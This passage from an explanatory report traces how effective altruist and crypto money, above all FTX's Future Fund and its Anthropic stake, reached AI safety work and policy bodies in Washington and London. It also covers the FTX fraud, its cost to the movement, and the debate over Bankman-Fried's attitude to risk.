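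### The Future Fund

His charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, launched its main programme, the Future Fund, in February 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund* (FTX Future Fund, 2022) promised at least $100 million that year for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. AI safety came first on its list of interests, followed by preventing biological catastrophes, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. The fund especially wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

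Beckstead, who had given away Moskovitz's money at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund, with a team that included MacAskill and Leopold Aschenbrenner.

The Future Fund's staff wanted to find out whether a small team could give away very large sums. One experiment was regranting, which gave outsiders budgets to spend at their own discretion. Aschenbrenner, under his forum name leopold, and Beckstead announced it in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022). The fund started with 20 regrantors and soon had more than 100, each with a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. When a regrantor proposed a grant, the staff checked mainly for conflicts of interest and possible harm, and usually answered within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how good their grants seemed.

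Regranting was meant to use local knowledge, since someone who works beside a promising researcher knows things that a distant grantmaker can't learn from an application form. The drawback is that the people a regrantor knows are mostly friends. The fund kept the regrantors' names private, and when it reported on the programme that June, some members of the movement asked for a list. Others answered that a public list would overwhelm regrantors with requests and make them wonder whether every new acquaintance wanted money. They were probably right, but the secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to see who was funding whom.

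The second experiment was an open call that lasted three weeks and drew over 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 69. Its staff thought this went somewhat worse than expected. They also made 25 grants and investments on their own initiative. By mid-June the totals were as follows (rounding means that the columns don't quite add up):

| Who found the project | Grants and investments | Total | To AI | AI's share |
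|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $11 million | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $5 million | 19% |
| The fund's staff | 25 | $73 million | $5 million | 7% |
| **All** | **262** | **$132 million** | **$20 million** | **15%** |

AI received about a seventh of the money. The largest category was the effective altruism movement, with $34 million, followed by biological risks, with $30 million. Regrantors gave AI a much larger share than the central staff did, perhaps because regrantors were more likely to know young researchers who needed $100,000 for a year.

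The AI figure was large for its field, though small beside the rest. The fund had reached $20 million within about four months of its launch, a pace of roughly $60 million a year, while Open Philanthropy had averaged about $40 million a year on AI risk.

By the autumn the fund had given more than $160 million. By TIME's count, about a fifth went to organisations connected with MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $1.2 million to Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. He had helped to found the Centre and had advisory roles at the other two. The grants show how few people stood between the donor and the recipients, but they aren't evidence of bad faith, because an adviser who believes in an organisation will often want to both help it and fund it. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt, with more than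 $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and the Future Fund's staff resigned together.

### What happened to FTX's Anthropic shares

Bankman-Fried's largest contribution to AI was a $500 million investment in Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, in October 2021. That was 25 times what the Future Fund had given to AI by June 2022. Mutual acquaintances had introduced the two men shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, and they shared a concern about powerful AI, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*.

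Anthropic announced its $580 million Series B round in 2022, 86% of which came from Bankman-Fried. Ellison and Nishad Singh, a senior engineer at FTX, also invested, as did Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic then had about 40 employees and, as with its first round, planned to spend the money on large safety experiments.

The $500 million bought 44,539,240 preferred shares in Anthropic, or about 13.56% of the company, Huxiu reports. Start-up investors usually get preferred shares, which normally turn into ordinary shares when the company goes public. FTX's stake shrank to 7.84% by February 2024 as Anthropic issued more shares to other investors, according to The Block.

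The administrators who took over FTX needed cash to repay its customers, and in 2024 they sold all of its Anthropic shares in two batches. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* describes the first, in March. A company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, agreed to buy about 16 million shares for nearly $500 million, and Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, agreed to spend nearly $100 million. The estate later sold the remaining 15 million or so at $30 each, for $452 million, according to Patrick's *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. The two sales total $1.336 billion, which matches the reported count of 44.5 million shares at $30 each.

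Comparing FTX's share count with the stock market price requires adjusting for a stock split. Anthropic replaced each ordinary share with ten on September 17, 2026, according to a company statement reported in Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). If FTX's preferred shares would have converted one for one before the split, they would have become about 445.4 million ordinary shares after it. Anthropic (2026) set its offer price at $83 on November 18.

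| | All of FTX's shares | Per original share |
|---|---|---|
| FTX buys, 2021 | $500 million | $11.23 |
| The estate sells, 2024 | $1.336 billion | $30 |
| At the offer price, November 2026 | $37.0 billion | $830 |

Ignoring the split would give $3.7 billion, a tenth of the correct figure. The $35 billion in the title of Grigera Naón's article, written two days before the pricing, is consistent with the larger figure, because 445.4 million shares at $78, then the top of the expected range, come to $34.7 billion. But the article treats the estate's entire $1.34 billion as Jane Street's spending. If Jane Street kept all the shares it agreed to buy in March 2024, they would be worth about $2.7 billion at the offer price.

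Bankman-Fried has complained from prison about the sale. With hindsight, the estate gave up more than $35 billion. But at the time it had customers waiting to be repaid and a stake in a young company that might have failed, and it sold for nearly three times what FTX had paid. The gain since then has gone to the buyers, who also included the Ford Foundation, a much older charity with no special link to effective altruism. For the movement, that gain would have been about nine times everything Open Philanthropy had directed by mid-2025, but Bankman-Fried had been investing his customers' money and had no right to give the proceeds to anyone.

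### Donors outside FTX

The largest crypto gift to an AI safety organisation went to the Future of Life Institute from Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum, the network on which ether runs. In 2020 the creators of a joke currency called Shiba Inu sent him half of all their coins without asking, partly as advertising. The price shot up the following spring, and in May 2021 Buterin gave away or destroyed most of the coins. He gave some to a fund for Covid relief in India, and the Future of Life Institute received coins worth about $665 million on paper.

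That is around four times what the Future Fund gave in total. A charity can't spend the full paper value of such a gift, because few people want to buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of a joke currency, and selling a lot of it drives the price down. Even at a large discount, the gift made a small non-profit one of the richest organisations concerned with AI risk.

Buterin was more of a sympathiser than a member of the movement. In the same month he gave GiveWell ether worth about $54 million and MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, about $4.4 million, so he clearly took the movement's recommendations seriously. But he also paid for research on slowing ageing, which effective altruists rarely rank among their top priorities. He wasn't earning to give, either, since he had started Ethereum because he cared about what it could do and had received the Shiba Inu coins without seeking them.

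Ben Delo, a British co-founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, was closer to the movement's ideal donor. He joined Giving What We Can, and when he signed the Giving Pledge in 2019 he said he wanted to protect humanity's long-term prospects. Tallinn's priorities were closer still, but he had made his money from Skype and kept only part of it in crypto. The largest donation MIRI received up to 2021, about $15.6 million in crypto tokens, came from an anonymous investor whose views on charity outsiders don't know.

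### Shared ideas, or shared friends?

Crypto and the rationalist side of the movement share some origins. In the 1990s, people who hoped technology would transform human life debated digital money, life extension and superhuman AI on the same email lists. Wei Dai, whose proposal for an electronic currency is cited in the paper that introduced bitcoin, later wrote regularly on LessWrong, as did Hal Finney, who received the first bitcoin payment. LessWrong members were discussing bitcoin by early 2011, when a coin cost about a dollar. Buying some then was a cheap bet with a small chance of an enormous gain, the kind that hits-based donors look for.

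That does not seem to have been the main connection, because most of the money did not come from rationalists who bought bitcoin early and held it. Some did do well, but most who discussed it bought little or none. Bankman-Fried, the largest donor inside the movement, arrived six years later from Wall Street, with no evident attachment to the ideals behind the technology. Bitcoin's inventor wanted people to be able to pay each other without trusting a company to hold their money, yet Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, held its customers' money. He went into crypto because its prices differed from one country to the next, and would presumably have traded anything else with price gaps as wide.

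Buterin, by contrast, believed strongly in crypto but was more loosely attached to effective altruism. His gift depended on the price of a single memecoin during one spring.

Timing explains much of the rest. Similar people with similar beliefs had been earning to give at hedge funds since about 2010, but none had become a billionaire by thirty. Alameda started weeks before the 2017 boom peaked, when prices differed widely between exchanges and most big trading firms had not yet entered the market. FTX was two years old when the next boom came.

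The movement did contribute a supply of people who trusted each other, which ordinary crypto traders lacked. Bankman-Fried could borrow $110 million in ether for an untested trading scheme, and hire staff who planned to give away most of their pay, because his lenders and employees wanted the profits to go to the same causes. The trust also outlasted the walkout. In 2022, when Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

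## What did the collapse of FTX change, and were the movement's ideas to blame?

Alameda was already spending FTX customers' money when MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried in the spring of 2022. FTX was bankrupt less than eight months later. The movement lost its fastest-growing source of funds and had to ask whether its ideas had helped cause the fraud.

### How the fraud worked

FTX promised to keep customers' deposits safe, but two arrangements let Alameda take them. For a long time FTX had no bank account of its own for dollar deposits, so customers wired their money to accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX's software also exempted Alameda from the process that closed ordinary customers' losing bets before their accounts fell below zero, which let Alameda's account go billions of dollars below zero. Whatever Alameda withdrew beyond its own balance came from other customers, who did not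 know they were lending to it.

This could continue only while most customers left their money on the exchange. In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, then announced he would sell his FTT. Customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars within days, and on November 11 FTX filed for bankruptcy. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026).

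A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. He argued on appeal that Kaplan had stopped him from showing that his investments were sound and would eventually have repaid everyone. The appeal judges rejected this argument in June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes their reasoning that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it. Under that reasoning, the later rise in the value of FTX's Anthropic shares does not help his case.

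Bankman-Fried also sought a new trial, which Kaplan refused in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). He applied for a presidential pardon in the week of the appeal ruling, and in September he asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports.

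### What it cost the movement

When they resigned, the Future Fund's staff warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. Some recipients had hired people or turned down other jobs because of those promises. Open Philanthropy invited affected recipients to apply for its own funding, but its assets had fallen with the stock market that year, and it was raising its standards for new grants.

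Even grantees who had already been paid could not be sure of keeping the money. American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to recover some gifts the company made before bankruptcy, because the money should have gone to its creditors. The Alignment Research Center, which had run the prize competition for getting an AI to report what it believes, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

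The largest repayment within the movement came from Effective Ventures, a British and an American charity that together housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects. They paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, which the announcement *EV updates* describes as equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid about $4.2 million and the American one about $22.5 million. The money had come either from FTX itself or from donors who knew it would fund the repayment, so Effective Ventures could tell new donors that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors.

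Eight days after the bankruptcy, the British charity reported itself to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The Commission opened a formal inquiry a month later. Two of the charity's trustees had ties to FTX. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund.

After the collapse, the other trustees excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from decisions about FTX, set its money aside and asked the National Crime Agency for legal protection in case they were handling the proceeds of crime. The Charity Commission concluded in its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that they had acted "diligently and quickly".

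The Commission was more critical of how the charity had run before. People could not always tell whether the two trustees were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and nobody trained trustees or staff to recognise one. The charity had not consistently followed its own financial policies as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. But it examined how the charity protected its money and managed conflicts, and did not rule on whether MacAskill and Beckstead should have trusted Bankman-Fried.

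Both men left the board during the inquiry. A third trustee resigned over an earlier safeguarding incident unrelated to FTX. Effective Ventures then decided to break itself up, turning its projects into independent organisations over one to two years. This made it less likely that one bad donor or lawsuit would endanger all of them. In 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism got a new chief executive, Zach Robinson.

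### Did people leave?

In December 2022 the research group Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed members of the movement. Satisfaction with the community had fallen slightly. About half of respondents said the crisis had made them concerned about the movement's central organisations or their leaders, and over 30% had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. The damage was probably worse than these results suggest, because people who had already left in disgust were unlikely to respond.

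Most of the public had no opinion of effective altruism before FTX collapsed. Earlier in 2022, Rethink Priorities had estimated that about 3% to 7% of American adults had heard of it, depending on how strictly it checked that they knew what the term meant. FTX was front-page news for weeks, and many people who follow finance or politics must have first heard of the movement as the philosophy of a man accused of stealing $8 billion.

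The movement's size is harder to track because it has no membership list. More than 7,000 people had taken Giving What We Can's pledge by March 2022, and more than 10,000 had by the end of 2025. This running total rises whenever anyone joins, so it could hide a slump. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that engagement with its programmes declined in 2023 and 2024 before growing again in 2025. AI safety seems to have avoided a decline. By McAleese's count, its full-time workforce nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. ChatGPT, which came out less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, presumably drew many of the newcomers, who had no need to call themselves effective altruists.

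### Double or nothing

Critics began to blame the movement's ideas almost at once. Five days after the bankruptcy, Tsipursky (2022) argued in *SBF's dangerous decision-making philosophy that brought down FTX* that maximising expected value led Bankman-Fried to take extreme risks, that he thought good ends justified stealing, and that his status in the movement discouraged people from checking up on him.

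The evidence about Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk is good because he explained his views in public. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), he first checked that the two Earths would not interact, since a second one might otherwise add less than the first, and then accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen objected that anyone who kept playing would end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that they might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence". He never actually said yes, but he clearly defended continuing to play.

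This is essentially the bet that 80,000 Hours would refuse. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so someone who cares only about expected value should never stop. After ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22 Earths, but the chance of winning all ten is only about one in 840. Winning all ten yields 1,024 Earths, and the other 839 cases leave nothing.

In 1956 J. L. Kelly Jr, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a rule for how much of his wealth a gambler should stake on a bet. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a gambler who follows the rule never stakes everything when there is any chance of losing. If a bet pays even money, the right fraction to stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. With a 51% chance of winning, that is 0.51 − 0.49,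 or 2%.

This is what happens to $100 over ten rounds:

| | Stake everything each time | Stake 2% each time |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | $121.90 | $100.40 |
| Best result | $102,400 | $121.90 |
| Worst result | $0 | $81.71 |
| Chance of ending with nothing | 99.88% | 0% |

The Kelly bettor makes very little in ten rounds, but after 10,000 rounds would typically have about seven times the original stake, while the other bettor would be broke.

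The Kelly rule does not prove that Bankman-Fried was being inconsistent. The all-in bettor has the higher average however long the game lasts, and if twice as many happy lives are exactly twice as good, the average is arguably what matters. Players in Cowen's game also could not stake just 2% of the Earth. Most people would rather conclude that something is wrong with a theory that implies they should play.

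Bankman-Fried knew the Kelly rule and had rejected it for his own money. *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022) reproduces his tweets from December 2020 about a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Under the Kelly rule, someone with $100,000 should bet about $10,000, but he said he would probably bet more like $50,000. If he bet half his money each time for ten rounds, he would have a 35% chance of losing every round and being left with about $100. A Kelly bettor who lost all ten rounds would still have about $35,000.

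His reason was that a donor's fortune is tiny compared with the trillions of dollars in the world, so losing it matters little and doubling it does about twice as much good. Others in the movement found this plausible. In a passage quoted by Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours tells him that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried agreed completely. (Wiblin later published clarifications of his views on risk.)

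But by then Bankman-Fried was, according to Wiblin's introduction of him, the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. The diminishing returns that 80,000 Hours warns very rich donors about therefore applied to him, so even someone who cared only about expected value should have been more careful.

Haghani and White think Bankman-Fried's indifference to risk may explain his story better than anything else, but they note that they are discussing how he bet his own money. His philosophy of risk can explain why Alameda was likely to lose more than it owned, but not why he covered the losses with other people's deposits. Judge Kaplan seems to have thought the risk-taking and the use of deposits were connected. According to a court reporter's post in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024), Kaplan described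 him at the sentencing as a man "willing to flip a coin" over the continued existence of life on earth, and then said that the funds were not Bankman-Fried's to use.

### Did he think the ends justified it?

The best evidence that he did comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend. She testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think utilitarianism could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". She said he had told her that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would produce the most good. Ellison had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to help the prosecution. But her account is very close to what Bankman-Fried had told Cowen, when he answered "That's correct" to the question of whether he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian.

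A few days after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried gave a different impression in messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper. She asked whether the ethics had mostly been a front, and he said yes, though not all of it. He later said he had meant the way companies advertise their good behaviour. It is hard to know how much weight to give such a statement from someone who, in Kaplan's view, repeatedly lied under oath.

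Effective altruists reply that their movement had told people not to behave like this. In September 2022, two months before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky warned in an essay that trying to maximise anything is perilous and that the movement relied on its members' moderation. In *What We Owe the Future*, published the month before, MacAskill warns of people who do harm while believing they are doing good. TIME notes that the invitation to a dinner celebrating the book named the host as "my friend, Sam Bankman-Fried".

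I have no doubt these warnings were sincere, and they count against the claim that effective altruism permits fraud.

"Stealing usually turns out badly" is a less reassuring safeguard than a flat prohibition, because it leaves more room for someone who is very confident in his own calculations to decide that he is the exception.

Ordinary greed and panic explain much of the rest. The appeal judges wrote that Bankman-Fried had used FTX as a "personal piggy bank" for real estate, political contributions and investments. According to Ellison, he told her to repay Alameda's lenders with customers' money in June 2022, after crypto prices had crashed and the lenders wanted their loans back. Many traders with no interest in philosophy have hidden a loss and gambled on winning it back. Alex Mashinsky, who founded the crypto lender Celsius and had no connection with effective altruism, misled customers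 about the safety of their deposits and got 12 years in prison. So the movement's ideas were not necessary for a fraud of this kind, though they may have made this one larger or easier for the perpetrators to excuse.

Nearly everyone in the movement knew nothing about the fraud, but Ellison and Nishad Singh, who both pleaded guilty, were effective altruists. Bankman-Fried had filled his companies with people who shared his goals, which may have made it easier for them to believe he was taking the money for a good reason.

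### What the leaders had heard

The claim about status does not depend on what Bankman-Fried privately believed. After the 2018 walkout, former colleagues told MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky that he was dishonest and kept bad books. By the end of that year, TIME reports, senior people were debating by email whether he should stay on the Centre for Effective Altruism's board. One of them wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". A person the Centre contacted in 2019 said that it had held an internal investigation and that MacAskill had conducted part of it.

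Some of TIME's sources say Bankman-Fried's position protected him. One early employee kept quiet because speaking against him might have ruined any chance of a job in the movement. Another person said Bankman-Fried had threatened them by saying that "Will and Holden" would believe him over them. An employee who quit in early 2018 remembers him differently. That employee was free to tell recruits not to join Alameda, signed no promise to keep quiet, and was paid for shares that the company had never put in writing.

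The warnings would not have revealed the later fraud, since FTX did not exist yet. Professional investors with much more access to FTX's finances also missed it. But unlike those investors, the movement's leaders had heard from several of Alameda's original staff, and they knew enough to keep their distance from Bankman-Fried. Instead MacAskill joined the Future Fund, told an 80,000 Hours interviewer in 2022 that he was "remarkably aligned with Sam", and recommended him to Musk. 80,000 Hours had also presented Bankman-Fried as a model of an ambitious, high-impact career. Six days after the bankruptcy, 80,000 Hours (2022) added a note to its interview with him saying that it "no longer endorse[d]" that view.

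Effective Ventures commissioned an independent investigation, which found no evidence that its staff or leaders had known about the fraud. The organization has since introduced more routine checks on donors. The former employee who remembered Bankman-Fried more kindly had argued for such checks, which take place whether or not anyone is suspicious, because people had noticed the warning signs in 2018 but disagreed about what they meant.

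## How did the movement's money and people reach government AI policy?

The movement reached government mainly through organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, and the collapse of FTX left this route intact. Open Philanthropy had been paying for AI policy advice in Washington since January 2019, when few politicians thought about the subject. By the time ChatGPT made AI policy urgent, people who had come through these organisations had worked in think tanks, Senate offices and the White House.

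### Think tanks

Open Philanthropy started with a grant of $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that governments would come under pressure to act as AI improved, and that the details of their response could matter enormously. Nobody could foresee those details in 2019, so it seemed better to pay for knowledgeable advisers than to back a particular policy.

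Most of CSET's founding team came from government, the intelligence agencies and universities. Its director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence community's research agency. Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board, came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy thought Matheny broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible per dollar, and warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million.

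Other foundations gave CSET far less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant page, for example, lists $3 million in March 2022 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity.

In 2022 Matheny became head of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American military since the 1940s, and Open Philanthropy began giving there too. Open Philanthropy announced that its first gift paid for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. A larger gift followed in October 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Matheny could spend both gifts at his discretion. He had the same discretion over $14 million that Open Philanthropy gave for biosecurity, and over the later gifts described in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology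 and Security Policy Center* and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Launch |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million | General support |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training, research fund |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology |
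| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training, research fund |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and security centre |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Policy training, China studies, other research |
| RAND | Undated | $14 million | Biosecurity |

These grants total almost $102 million for CSET and $41 million for RAND. CSET could hardly have existed without the money. RAND did not depend on it, because its funding comes mainly from government contracts, but the grants let Matheny build up research on a subject that no government client had commissioned.

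### Paying for staff in Congress

Remco Zwetsloot, who helped recruit CSET's staff, kept meeting people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and there were few programmes to train them. Open Philanthropy agreed to try one, and in January 2022 it put $2,869,940 into a fellowship for 15 people, about $190,000 each including running costs. Zwetsloot then turned the programme into a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

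He described how the fellowship works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, then they and the host offices choose each other. Horizon funds a year or two of full-time work, with a base salary of $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for recent graduates. It keeps pay well below what technology companies offer because it wants people who will stay in government afterwards.

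Open Philanthropy lists ten of the first 15 fellows in think tanks and other non-profits, two in the Senate and three in federal departments, where one helped run the programme that sent out free Covid tests. By autumn 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

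Horizon says it has many donors with different political views. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon, of which Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another 59% came through donor-advised funds, which don't have to disclose whose money they pass on. Open Philanthropy has sent grants through one of these funds, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so the couple's share may be larger than 39%.

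### What Politico found in October 2023

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of Horizon that made the fellowships controversial. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that the investigation found Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was working on AI legislation with three other senators, each of whom had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed that the government license advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

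Politico established where the fellows worked and who paid them. It inferred the rest from their connections, describing them as tied to a network that was steering Washington towards long-term risks. It also cited critics who feared this focus would distract Congress from rules that would restrain companies now. Lazzaro's summary goes further by calling the influence covert, which seems unfair because Open Philanthropy had published the first fellows' names and hosts on its website. But a voter who read about a senator's AI bill would not have known that a donor was paying one of the senator's aides.

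According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, an Open Philanthropy spokesman responded that the organization played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Zwetsloot said Horizon takes no policy positions and turns down donors who want particular policies in return. He added that people who have worked at an AI company are sometimes its sharpest critics.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to put its own people in Congress, where they might write the rules for it. His objection may still apply to Open Philanthropy, even though it isn't an AI company, because Moskovitz owned part of one.

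Quite possibly, nobody told the fellows what to think. A donor who wants Congress to worry about advanced AI doesn't need to give instructions if applicants already worry about it, though it is unclear how many do. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows disagree about effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. Nobody has published an example of a fellow changing a bill to suit a donor.

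Companies were also paying for congressional staff. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and others were supporting AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. These companies had a more direct interest in weak regulation than Moskovitz had in strong regulation.

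### University centres and lobbyists

Universities supplied some of the movement's policy experts. The Centre for the Governance of AI began at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford and later became independent. Toner was an affiliate there while she studied AI in Beijing. Jade Leung, another early member, went on to OpenAI and then to the British government. Open Philanthropy also funded technical researchers, such as Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, who later advised officials.

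Until 2023 most of these people wrote reports and gave briefings, but that year some began to lobby. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit with Open Philanthropy funding, registered its first federal lobbyist that autumn (Matsakis, 2023, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*). It also set up a political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, to campaign for legislation.

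Several new AI policy groups appeared at about the same time. Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance, funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard, funded Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. Daniel Colson, a former organiser of such groups, started the AI Policy Institute with money from anonymous donors. By then he was trying to distance himself from the movement. Matsakis thought they all belonged to the same ideological tradition, whatever they called themselves.

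### Britain's taskforce

In Britain, people close to the movement entered government more directly than in America. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge of a new AI taskforce. Hogarth had warned in the Financial Times that April about a race to build "God-like AI". His first report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), says that when he arrived, the responsible department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher in frontier AI (the most advanced models), who had paused his PhD to take the job.

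Hogarth hired quickly and drew on the movement's organisations. His first recruits included people from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Russell's group at Berkeley, as well as from DeepMind and Microsoft. He also partnered with RAND and ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had started ARC Evals, joined the advisory board.

Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) objected to these appointments. It pointed out that David Krueger, one of two outside academics whom Hogarth named as experts, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies, though sums like that normally pay for a laboratory. It gave equal attention to company ties. DeepMind's founders had invested in a firm that Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair, had co-founded, and Google had given millions to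 the Montreal institute of another adviser, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

The rest of the seven-member board had little to do with the movement. It included the head of GCHQ (Britain's electronic spy agency), two other national security officials and a doctor. The partners also included a cybersecurity firm and a group that studied AI's social effects.

Sunak held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Clifford and Jonathan Black, a senior official, prepared it. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the dangers of frontier AI, and leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. More than a hundred unions, charities and researchers had complained in an open letter that the summit left out the people AI was already affecting.

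The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute. By 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. It named Leung chief technology officer, alongside three research directors with backgrounds in university and company research. The movement's contacts had helped start the institute, but government salaries could now attract people who had never heard of those contacts.

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would no longer work on bias. Hogarth said the institute's focus had always been security, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that it had studied social biases and invited grant applications on the subject. People who think AI safety crowds out work on present harms can fairly cite the change, although nothing suggests that effective altruists asked for it. By September 2025 Sunak was seeking clearance for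 a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, according to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

### Biden's executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of their safety tests. RAND helped write the order, and this is the best-documented case of the network influencing a particular policy.

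Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican opponent of the order, collected the evidence of RAND's role in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Matheny had said days before the signing that RAND was helping. A RAND spokesperson later said this help consisted of initial recommendations for some provisions, but Politico reported that RAND's staff had written "substantial" drafts, particularly for Section 4. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier.

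That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone already helping with the order would naturally recommend the same things in public. The drafts are stronger evidence. Still, White House officials decided what to keep, and RAND's ideas had other supporters. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other companies had promised in July to test their models before release, so part of Section 4 turned promises into rules. Civil rights groups and unions had asked for other parts of the order, which dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and privacy.

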